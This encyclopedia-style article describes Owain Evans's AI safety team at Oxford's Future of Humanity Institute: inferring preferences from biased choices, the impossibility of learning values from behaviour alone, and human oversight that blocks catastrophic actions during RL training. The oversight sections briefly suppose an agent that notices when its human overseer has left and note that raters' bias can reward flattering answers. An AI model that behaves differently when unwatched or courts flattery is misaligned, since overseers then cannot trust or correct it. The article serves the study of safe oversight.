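# Owain Evans's AI safety team at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2016–2019

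## The team, its setting and the problem it took on

From about 2016 to 2019, Owain Evans led a small AI safety team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford. AI safety is research into making AI systems do what people want without causing serious harm. Evans worked mostly with interns and outside collaborators. They tried to infer people's preferences from their inconsistent choices and to let a human block an AI system's dangerous actions while it learns. With the non-profit Ought, they also tried to predict and scale up careful human judgment. Evans now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley.

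### The institute and the team

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with funding from James Martin through the Oxford school named after him. Bostrom gathered philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study large questions about humanity's future. AI was a minor topic at first. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their early work dealt with the ethics of human enhancement.

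In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg traces its turn towards AI to a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). While Bostrom was writing, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers, who worked on the design of AI systems rather than on policy. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in this work. FHI responded by sending its people to publish at the main AI conferences, which helps to explain why Evans's team wrote so many short conference and workshop papers.

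Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree in philosophy and mathematics from Columbia University and a PhD in philosophy from MIT, finished in 2015 under a philosopher of science, Roger White, and a machine-learning researcher, Vikash Mansinghka. As a doctoral student, Evans co-wrote papers with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum on working out people's goals and preferences. FHI hired Evans as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015 and as a research scientist in 2017. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Evans at an FHI seminar as early as May 2012.

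The team's exact membership is unclear. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) *Annual Review 2016* lists Evans as the manager of an internship programme in AI safety and machine learning. David Abel and Daniel Filan were research interns that year, and David Krueger collaborated as an external consultant. John Salvatier, a professional software engineer, co-wrote papers and code. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who later led Ought, shared both of Evans's main grants. FHI hired Jan Leike in 2016, but he soon moved to DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, and stayed on at FHI only as an associate. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* uses the phrase "Owain's team" and names three new interns helping Evans: Girish Sastry, William Saunders and Neal Jean.

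So the team was one researcher with a lasting post and other people who came for a project. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised paid internships of about twelve weeks, starting from September 2018, for people with a background in machine learning, computer science or mathematics. It preferred applicants with research experience but did not require it.

Other people at FHI worked on AI safety during the same period, outside Evans's team. Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau studied how to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without it learning from the interruptions. Eric Drexler was developing the idea that advanced AI might take the form of many separate services, with no need for a single agent pursuing goals. FHI and DeepMind researchers also met weekly and held a monthly joint seminar, where Evans led at least one discussion. Crediting an idea to Evans's team therefore requires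 separating it from FHI's other safety work and from conversations with DeepMind.

The dates are approximate too. 2016 is a reasonable start because the first important paper appeared in December 2015 and the internship programme grew during 2016. Evans joined Ought in San Francisco in 2019 but kept the FHI post, which is still listed as current on a CV that includes publications from 2020. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

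The team's work ran on little money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, awarded Evans and Stuhlmüller about $227,000 for 2015–2018 to work on inferring human values. The grant came from a programme that Elon Musk had seeded with $10 million, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. A second grant of $225,000, for 2018–2021, paid for work on factored cognition, which means solving a hard question by splitting it into small parts that people or models can answer separately. Together the two grants come to roughly $75,000 a year, whereas FHI expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017. The team cost more than the grants covered, because Evans's own posts were named after other funders. His postdoctoral fellowship was named after the reinsurance company Amlin, and a later one after the Alexander Tamas Initiative.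 The team was still small, as was FHI, which had around 24 people at the end of 2016, counting associates and support staff.

### Learning from reward, and learning the reward

Most of the team's papers start from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Suppose a program is to guide a commuter home on foot from the railway station. RL researchers would describe her walk as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

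- The *states* are the situations she can be in, here the street corner where she is standing.
- The *actions* are the streets she can take from that corner.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each result. If she heads for the level crossing, she might get straight over four times in five and find the barrier down otherwise.
- The *reward* is a number for each step: perhaps minus one for every minute of walking and plus thirty for reaching her door.
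- The *discount factor*, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, so in this case a street for every corner. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on. A program that already knew the probabilities and rewards could simply calculate this policy. RL is for the case where it does not know them and has to try routes and see how they score.

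Somebody still has to choose the rewards. If the programmer counts only minutes, the program may learn to send the commuter down an unlit alley that she hates, and by its own score it will have done well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to avoid writing the rewards by hand. The program watches how she walks home and asks which rewards would make sense of what she does. In the Bayesian version, which Evans's team used, it weighs each candidate reward function R by the rule

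P(R | walk) ∝ P(walk | R) × P(R).

The last term is how plausible R seemed beforehand. The middle term is the probability that someone with the preferences described by R would have taken that walk. If she often takes the long way through the park, reward functions that give points for the park become more probable.

The middle term is difficult because it needs a model of how people turn preferences into behaviour. Economists and AI researchers usually assumed that people choose the best available plan. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reproduces the grant proposal in which Evans explained why this assumption fails. People cannot compare as many routes as Google Maps can, and they often do not know how their surroundings work. They also procrastinate and act on impulse, so their choices in the moment conflict with their earlier plans.

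Any of these can mislead the program. If a footbridge opened last week and the commuter hasn't heard about it, she walks the long way, and the program concludes that she dislikes bridges. Or she leaves the station meaning to go home, passes a pub, goes in and regrets it. The program concludes that she wanted an evening in the pub. If she gives in every Friday, watching her for another month won't correct the error, because the program's model of her is wrong and more data of the same kind only reinforces the wrong conclusion. Evans proposed including ignorance and inconsistency in the model, so that the program could consider the explanation that she wants to go home but gives in to temptation when she passes a pub. The proposal also raised the much bigger question of whether a machine could learn all of human values this way.

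In human-in-the-loop RL, a person gives feedback or intervenes while the agent is still learning. This matters most where a mistake is irreversible. A guide that learns by trial and error that nobody should walk along the railway line learns it only after sending someone there. A person who says "no" at the right moment can prevent that, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Abel thought that even sparse feedback might be enough to keep an agent away from catastrophic actions. But the person has to watch the agent as it learns, and RL agents can need a very large number of attempts.

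Her time is even scarcer when a question needs careful thought. She might want a week to consider whether to move closer to work, and a learning system would benefit from thousands of such answers. By 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Krueger had a project on this problem, titled "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". They hoped to train a system mainly on quick, easily collected evidence of what a person would conclude after long deliberation.

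The problem common to all this work was how a machine can learn what people want when their choices are flawed and their time is scarce. The 2015 grant proposal dealt only with the flawed choices. The two newer projects added the shortage of time, and Kumar's profile shows that both were already under way in September 2016. All three lines of work therefore existed in outline near the beginning, well before Evans joined Ought.

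### What the team produced

Evans's CV and FHI's reports allow a fairly full list of the main outputs.

- Late 2015: *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, which Evans presented at the AAAI conference on AI in February 2016. A shorter companion, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, dealt with short-sighted and approximate planners.
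- From spring 2016: *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, a free interactive textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, with a software library. Evans meant it partly to draw people with mathematical and programming skills into AI safety.
- Late 2016: two workshop papers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Abel, Salvatier, Stuhlmüller and Evans wrote *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier wrote *Active Reinforcement Learning*, about an agent that must pay each time it looks at its reward.
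- July 2017: *Trial without Error*, by Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans, on having a human block catastrophic actions during training.
- 2018: *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, a technical report with seven authors, and a further paper on active RL by Sebastian Schulze and Evans.
- 2019: *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, with Zachary Kenton, Angelos Filos and Yarin Gal, and *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, with Saunders and Stuhlmüller. The second concerns a proposal to build a stronger system out of many calls to a model, train a new model to imitate that system, and repeat.

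Few of these are full conference papers. Several are workshop papers or technical reports, which is unsurprising given that members often stayed for only a few months.

### The survey of AI researchers

The paper that brought Evans the most public attention falls outside these lines of research. In May 2017 Katja Grace, Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Evans released *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, based on a 2016 survey of hundreds of AI researchers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Altmetric, which tracks how widely people discuss research, ranked the paper 16th among all academic papers of 2017. Grace led the survey and has led every repeat, so it is only partly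 Evans's work and hardly the team's.

The latest repeat with published results took place in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers, who collectively put the 50% point at 2047. The estimate had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in a 2022 survey, so thirteen of the fourteen years of change came between the last two surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

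These dates are weak evidence about when such machines will arrive. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers averaging 17 years away. Those asked for the chance by a set of fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined answer moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The survey is better evidence of how opinion in the field has shifted, because Grace kept the questions almost identical between rounds.

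The 2047 figure is also getting old, since it rests on answers that researchers gave in the autumn of 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on it. Grace, who runs the survey at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, mentions a fourth round in 2024 in the group's *FAQ*, with results "coming soon".

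## Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Evans started with the problem of people's flawed choices, which the 2015 grant was meant to address. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a model of people's mistakes, and in 2015 the usual model was random noise, which assumes that people mostly choose the better option but occasionally make errors. Random errors do little harm because they largely cancel out over many observations.

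*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. This person errs in the same direction each time, so a program that allows only for random errors will infer that the person values smoking. The program will also correctly predict that the person will smoke the next day, so testing its predictions would not reveal the mistaken inference.

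### A model of temptation

The remedy was to write down how an inconsistent person plans and then run that model backwards. It starts from a standard rule called softmax, which makes the probability of an action a proportional to

e^(α × EU(a)).

EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, meaning how good the person expects its results to be, now and later. The number α controls how random the choices are. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and the higher α is, the more reliably the person picks the best option. If two options have expected utilities of 5.0 and 4.5, a person with α = 1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and a person with α = 10 picks it 99% of the time. Ordinary IRL uses this rule too, so the rule alone does not help infer the smoker's preferences.

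The new part is hyperbolic discounting. Under the ordinary discount factor γ, the ranking of two rewards stays the same as both come closer. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies the utility of something d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. This curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, so the person gives disproportionate weight to rewards that are close.

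Suppose that Alice, a character in the paper, has k = 1. A donut shop worth 10 to her lies on the way to a vegetarian cafe worth 18. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| Where Alice is | Value of the donut shop | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 4 steps from the shop and 6 from the cafe | 10/5 = 2.0 | 18/7 = 2.57 |
| 1 step from the shop and 3 from the cafe | 10/2 = 5.0 | 18/4 = 4.5 |

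Alice sets out for the cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way and eats a donut. Two steps from the shop she still prefers the cafe, by 3.6 to 3.33, so she changes her mind at the last moment. An observer who assumes she is rational sees her stop with the cafe just ahead and infers that she likes donuts better, although the cafe is worth almost twice as much to her.

Alice is a Naive agent: she expects her later self to weigh things up as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated, so she knows that she will give in if she passes the shop. She therefore expects the short route to end in a donut, which is worth 2.0 to her at the start. If a 7-step route reaches the cafe without passing the shop, it is worth 18/8 = 2.25, and she takes it. A rational person would never take that route when a 6-step route leads to the same cafe.

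The two agents' formulas differ by one term. Both add up future utilities and use a counter d to record how far ahead each utility is. When predicting its own later choices, the Naive agent keeps counting d from the present, while the Sophisticated agent resets d to zero at each later choice, as will happen when it actually makes that choice.

Evans and colleagues also let agents have false beliefs about the world. Each agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, such as the noodle shop being open, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes more. Someone who walks towards a closed noodle shop and ends up at the cafe may not have known the shop was closed.

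### Inferring everything at once

The observer knows none of this in advance. It has to work out five things together:

- the utilities U of the restaurants
- the agent's beliefs p(s) about the state of the world
- the agent's type Y: no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated
- the discount rate k
- the noise parameter α.

With θ standing for the whole set, the Bayesian rule from the commuter's walk becomes

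P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Evans and colleagues gave each parameter a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid and computed the result for every combination of values. This method is exact but practical only in very small worlds.

Inferring preferences and biases jointly matters because the value inferred from a choice depends on the biases assumed. In the example above, if Alice is Naive, has k = 1 and set out for the cafe, it must be worth more than 14 to her, or she would not have headed for it, and less than 20, or she would have walked past the donuts. Beth's detour implies a value between 16 and 20. If a rational person who does not discount walks to the cafe, that shows only that it is worth more than 10 to them.

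A bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole wherever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

The grid in the AAAI paper has a second donut shop, slightly nearer to the start. Someone who wanted donuts all along would have gone there, so Alice's path is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Under the model, she is therefore either Naive or extremely erratic.

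Another test used three walks by one character, who ate twice at a donut chain and once at the cafe after a detour like Beth's. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the cafe. This probability rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of heavy noise. A model without time inconsistency gave a preference for donuts a higher probability and treated the detour as noise.

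### Whether people reason the same way

Because Alice and Beth are fictional and can't be asked what they prefer, the researchers compared the model's conclusions with those of people they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Kumar reports that they treated human judgments about simple everyday situations as a "gold standard".

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which the character walked efficiently to the cafe, and then saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. However, the earlier episodes had made the character's taste fairly clear, and participants were given temptation as a possible explanation, though people in a pilot study had come up with the same four explanations in their own words.

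In the second experiment, the researchers showed no earlier episodes and did not tell participants that the character knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, and the researchers sorted the explanations into four main categories. Mistaken beliefs (Alice did not know about the nearer donut shop) and simple preferences (she liked the further one better) now ranked above temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because that explanation works only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. The model's top three categories matched the participants', which, with four categories, means only that both placed the same one last.

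In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which place the character preferred. Evans and colleagues wrote that a majority, 54%, inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split.

Even that interval looks too narrow. If each of the 50 people gave one yes-or-no answer, 54% means 27 people against 23. The standard error is then √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50), or about 7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 68%. The narrower interval could be right if people answered on a scale, but then 54% would be an average rating, not a share of people. The paper does not specify how they answered. Either way, the experiment does not establish a majority. It does suggest that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the favourite, although guessing would also have produced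 a result near 50%.

The grant proposal included a plan for a harder test on real-world data, which would have compared the results with people's own judgments of their preferences. That test would have been much closer to the smoker's case. The published experiments instead used invented characters and the opinions of strangers. Evans and colleagues listed more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment as the next priorities.

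### Other kinds of error, and a textbook

The companion paper on bounded agents applied the same method to people who plan badly. In one scenario, which Evans and colleagues included in the slides for their AAAI talk, a friend asks you for comments on a paper. Promising to help lowers your utility only slightly. Doing the work lowers it by 1, and after that you gain R for every day left before the deadline. A rational agent either does the work immediately or never promises. A Naive agent promises, then puts the work off each day because it expects to do it the next.

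The researchers used two models to estimate R from a week of an agent stalling like this. Both estimates were low, but the model that allowed for discounting gave a somewhat higher one because it could attribute part of the delay to impatience. This reduced the error, but the agent's behavior was still ambiguous.

In another scenario, a hiker named John chooses between a spectacular peak with a small risk of disaster and a duller, safer one. John might plan by imagining a few possible outcomes. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten outcomes, there is about a 90% chance that none of them includes the disaster. If he then chooses the spectacular peak, an observer who assumes he weighs the risk exactly has to conclude that he values the view very highly. The paper also covers short-sighted agents, who ignore rewards beyond a certain time or ignore what they could learn by trying something new.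 Someone of the second kind may eat at the same restaurant every week because they don't consider that trying another could help them choose better in future.

Evans (2017) summed up both papers in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*. He claimed that ordinary IRL can be "arbitrarily mistaken" about biased agents even in simple, everyday problems, but that a modified version can recover their true preferences.

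The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* teaches readers to build these models. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, and the language WebPPL can infer from the result the hidden values that probably produced it. An agent takes about twenty lines of code. One function chooses an action using expected utilities estimated by a second function, which calls the first to predict later choices. Replacing "delay+1" with "0" in that call turns a Naive agent into a Sophisticated one.

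According to the Future of Humanity Institute's release announcement, the book moves from single decisions to long sequences of them, and readers can edit and run the code in a browser. Kumar credits Evans with leading the writing and the software library, Daniel Filan with substantial contributions as a research assistant, and John Salvatier with much of the library's visual work. Andreas Stuhlmüller planned to teach from the book at a summer school run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The book is still online. According to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, a June 2026 machine-made copy of the project's code page, WebPPL is no longer actively maintained, and the site relies on a frozen 2019 build to keep the examples running.

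### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

The claim that modified IRL recovers true preferences met its most serious challenge from inside FHI. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided a person into a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour, well or badly. They then gave the observer every advantage: it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any reward function at all fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The smoker might

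- want to quit and keep giving in
- want nothing, and smoke out of blind habit
- want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and do it perfectly
- want to avoid everything they do, and be perfectly self-defeating.

All four predict the same cigarettes, so more observation cannot separate them.

Scientists normally break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and proved that choosing the simplest one doesn't help. Describing any of the last three explanations takes little more code than describing the behaviour, so they are among the simplest available. Any explanation also has a mirror image, with the opposite wants and the opposite planner, that takes only slightly more code to describe.

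The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. The authors also argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The result for the mirror-image explanation does not depend on this unproven claim. Accepting that explanation would be the worst mistake, because a machine that did so would work against everything the person wants.

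The team's own formula also has a mirror image, since changing the sign of α and of every utility leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Evans and colleagues did not encounter this problem because they restricted α to zero or above, which assumes that people on the whole pursue what they want. Few would dispute that assumption, but neither it nor the model's short list of biases came from the data. The true preferences can be recovered only if that list is right.

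Armstrong and Mindermann themselves replied that somebody has to supply assumptions about human error, and that this is manageable. They argued that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone. A designer could build in some of these, for instance that a person who regrets an act probably did not want it.

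It is unclear how many assumptions would be enough. *What are biases anyway* (2021) points out that asking people what they want also means assuming their answers are accurate. The post describes many ways to represent a bias formally, none of which seems universal.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Supplying assumptions is risky because they may exclude the true explanation of a person's choices. Evans was among the first to describe this risk. His 2017 blog post with Steinhardt, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, includes a simulation in which a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a model that allowed only for noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise and returned roughly to its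 starting estimate. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the wrong answer.

Forgetting, like temptation, can mislead a program about someone's preferences. A program that ignores it might conclude that someone who keeps resetting a password enjoys doing so. Long-term plans are even harder to interpret. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program with the right goal but a slightly wrong model of how the task leads to it may do worse. Training for accurate prediction would then select the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans still considered IRL a promising approach.

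If researchers can't list the biases correctly, a program might be able to learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea on simulated agents in small grid worlds, including Naive and Sophisticated agents modelled on the team's. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour.

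Because of the impossibility result, they had to make some assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and also that either the agent is close to rational or the program is given the agent's rewards in some tasks. When they neither initialized the network as a rational planner nor supplied known rewards, acting on the inferred rewards earned at best about 3% of the maximum.

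Under these assumptions, methods that learned the bias earned between 85% and 90% on average. The same kind of network earned 67% when it assumed a perfect planner and 80% when it assumed a noisy one. But the network planned imprecisely. For a perfectly rational agent, exact calculation earned 98.1%, while the learned versions earned about 86% or 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation lost more than learning the bias gained.

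The full results are more mixed, and which approach does better depends heavily on the kind of error. For a Naive agent with noisy choices, the exact method, which makes no allowance for bias, earned 48%, while a network that had learned from known rewards earned 98.5%. The study involved no human behaviour.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

The usual assumptions have changed little. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list perfect rationality, softmax noise and a related rule as the most common models of behaviour, although real people are much more complicated. That paper and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examine how far a model of behaviour can be from the truth before the inferred rewards become inaccurate, rather than focusing on any single bias.

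Preference training of language models inherits the difficulty. In the common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

The developer then trains the model to write answers that score highly. The formula relating scores to raters' choices is softmax with two options and α = 1. Comparing finished answers avoids some of the problems in Alice's case, because the rater doesn't have to plan a route or pass a shop, but other systematic errors remain. If raters choose a flattering answer over an accurate one 70% of the time, its fitted score will be about 0.85 higher. Hiring more raters with the same bias would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

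Developers also train models on written principles and on other models' judgments, which can correct some of the raters' errors. Somebody still has to decide which judgments count as errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't be determined from data about people's choices alone, no matter how much there is.

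## Letting a human block dangerous actions during learning

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns from its mistakes, so even one that knew exactly what people want could do harm while learning how to achieve it. Mistakes are harmless in a video game, where a program can lose a million lives while learning to play well, but they can do harm on a public road.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, considered two ways around this. Engineers can train the agent in a simulation, but simulated people don't react as real people do, and the tasks that involve people are the ones where safety matters most. The agent can also start by copying a careful human, but any copy is imperfect, and further training can introduce dangerous behaviour. Saunders and colleagues concluded that somebody has to watch the agent and be ready to stop it, as test drivers already did with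 self-driving cars. According to Evans's talk slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, drivers in Google's cars stepped in once every 1,244 miles in 2015 and once every 5,128 miles in 2016.

### A program between the agent and the world

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Abel, Salvatier and colleagues put a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment. The program consults a human and can change anything that passes between them. The human can use it to change the rewards to steer the agent towards better behaviour, change the states to keep the agent in a simulation until it seems ready for the real world, or change the actions to stop it from doing something dangerous.

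Suppose an agent on a grid tries to step right, into a lava pit. The human blocks the action, so the agent stays where it is. The program then gives the agent the same square as its new state, with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person intervened.

The program doesn't access the agent's internals, so it works with any learning algorithm. This is useful because researchers usually try many algorithms on a hard problem. The drawback is that the agent can't request advice where it is uncertain, and the human can't adapt the advice to what the agent has already learned.

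A human can block bad actions without knowing which action is best. Abel and colleagues proved that if the human's estimate of each action's long-run value is never wrong by more than β, the human can block every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one without ever blocking the best action. For example, suppose β = 1 and the best action is worth 10. It looks worth at least 9 and no action looks worth more than 11, so it is never blocked. Any other allowed action must look worth at least 7, so it is really worth at least 6. A single mistake therefore loses at most 4β, though an agent that keeps making such mistakes can lose more in total.

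Abel and colleagues tested the idea with a program instead of a human doing the blocking. In Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, the program stopped the paddle from breaking a speed limit. An agent without blocking eventually learned to keep its speed down and scored almost as well after 400,000 actions, but its total score over the whole period was about five times worse. In a simulated taxi, blocking drop-offs anywhere except the passenger's destination made learning faster.

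In a small world, the human can leave once the agent has tried every catastrophic action, because the program stores each one and blocks it from then on. Evans points out in the slides *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL* that the program has to stay, because some algorithms sometimes choose actions at random and would keep trying the forbidden ones. The slides also consider an advanced agent that can tell when the human has left. The agent would have no reason to behave differently, since the program would still block the same actions. This depends on the program blocking everything the human would have blocked. In a large world nobody can list all the catastrophic actions, so the program needs a classifier that can recognise new ones.

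### Human Intervention RL

Saunders and colleagues built such a classifier and tested it with real people in a scheme they called HIRL, for Human Intervention RL. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving too slowly is a tolerable mistake for a learner, and hitting a pedestrian is not. The scheme has three stages:

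1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and sends a safe action to the game. The agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, a neural network, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker takes over and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker never stops overseeing the agent.

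The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer catastrophes through but blocks more safe actions. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the researchers could start with a very low threshold and raise it only until the agent was able to learn the game.

They tried HIRL on three Atari games, with Saunders and Sastry, both interns, as the overseers. Nothing in an Atari game is actually catastrophic, so they chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

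| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. HIRL agents also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, still far from the goal of none. An early Blocker for that game failed in situations unlike its training data, and the researchers got the lower rate only after correcting labeling mistakes and retraining the Blocker.

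A Blocker can also protect agents other than the one it learned from. The Pong Blocker stopped several other agents from causing any catastrophes, including an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

These cases were easy in one respect, because the overseer could prevent each catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. Intervening at the last moment is often too late, as in Evans's example of a truck speeding on a slippery road, where braking just before the crash doesn't help. An overseer can allow for this by blocking actions well before they become dangerous, but someone still has to foresee the danger. The environment also has to change slowly enough for a person to react.

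### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme, which punished catastrophes heavily and let the agent learn to avoid them. In two of the three games, Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward the agent could get in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents kept causing occasional catastrophes in all three games.

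To find out why, the researchers counted how often a HIRL agent that had learned Pong still attempted a catastrophic action. They varied whether it was still learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random or always took the one it rated highest.

| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random (normal training) | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the top-rated action | Yes | 0.079 |
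| Partly random | No | 0.003 |
| Always the top-rated action | No | 0 |

In normal training, the agent attempted a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes. Removing randomness while the agent was still learning raised the rate, so randomness was not the main cause. The rate fell when learning stopped, which suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it rarely met the penalty and gradually forgot about it. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game. An agent can't master a task without learning, so something has to keep blocking its catastrophic actions.

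### The price of a safe agent

The human's time is the main obstacle to using HIRL on harder problems. Saunders and colleagues estimated it with a simple formula:

C = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the overseer's time.

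The middle number is so small because the agent was new to the game and kept making mistakes. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent already this careful, the oversight needed to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or most of a year of eight-hour days.

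Collecting training data for the Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer. The Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, and a careful agent produces very few of them, so the human spends nearly all the time approving safe actions. The human still has to oversee an agent that seems careful, because the Blocker is meant to stop its rare mistakes. Faster learning can make the problem worse, because the agent may stop making mistakes before there are enough examples to train the Blocker.

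A person also has to watch for longer when dangers are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds a frame, overseeing it would take a person two and a half years.

Saunders and colleagues stated in the paper's abstract that their implementation would not scale. The reviewer Larks, who assessed the year's AI safety research for donors in 2017, was most impressed by this, because researchers seldom publish negative results. The conclusion was about this version of HIRL, and the paper also proposed remedies. An agent could look for catastrophes early, while the human is watching. It could call the human only when it comes near danger or reaches somewhere unfamiliar. The human could explain what made an action catastrophic. The agent could also learn a model of how the world works, so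 that it could predict some dangers without encountering them first.

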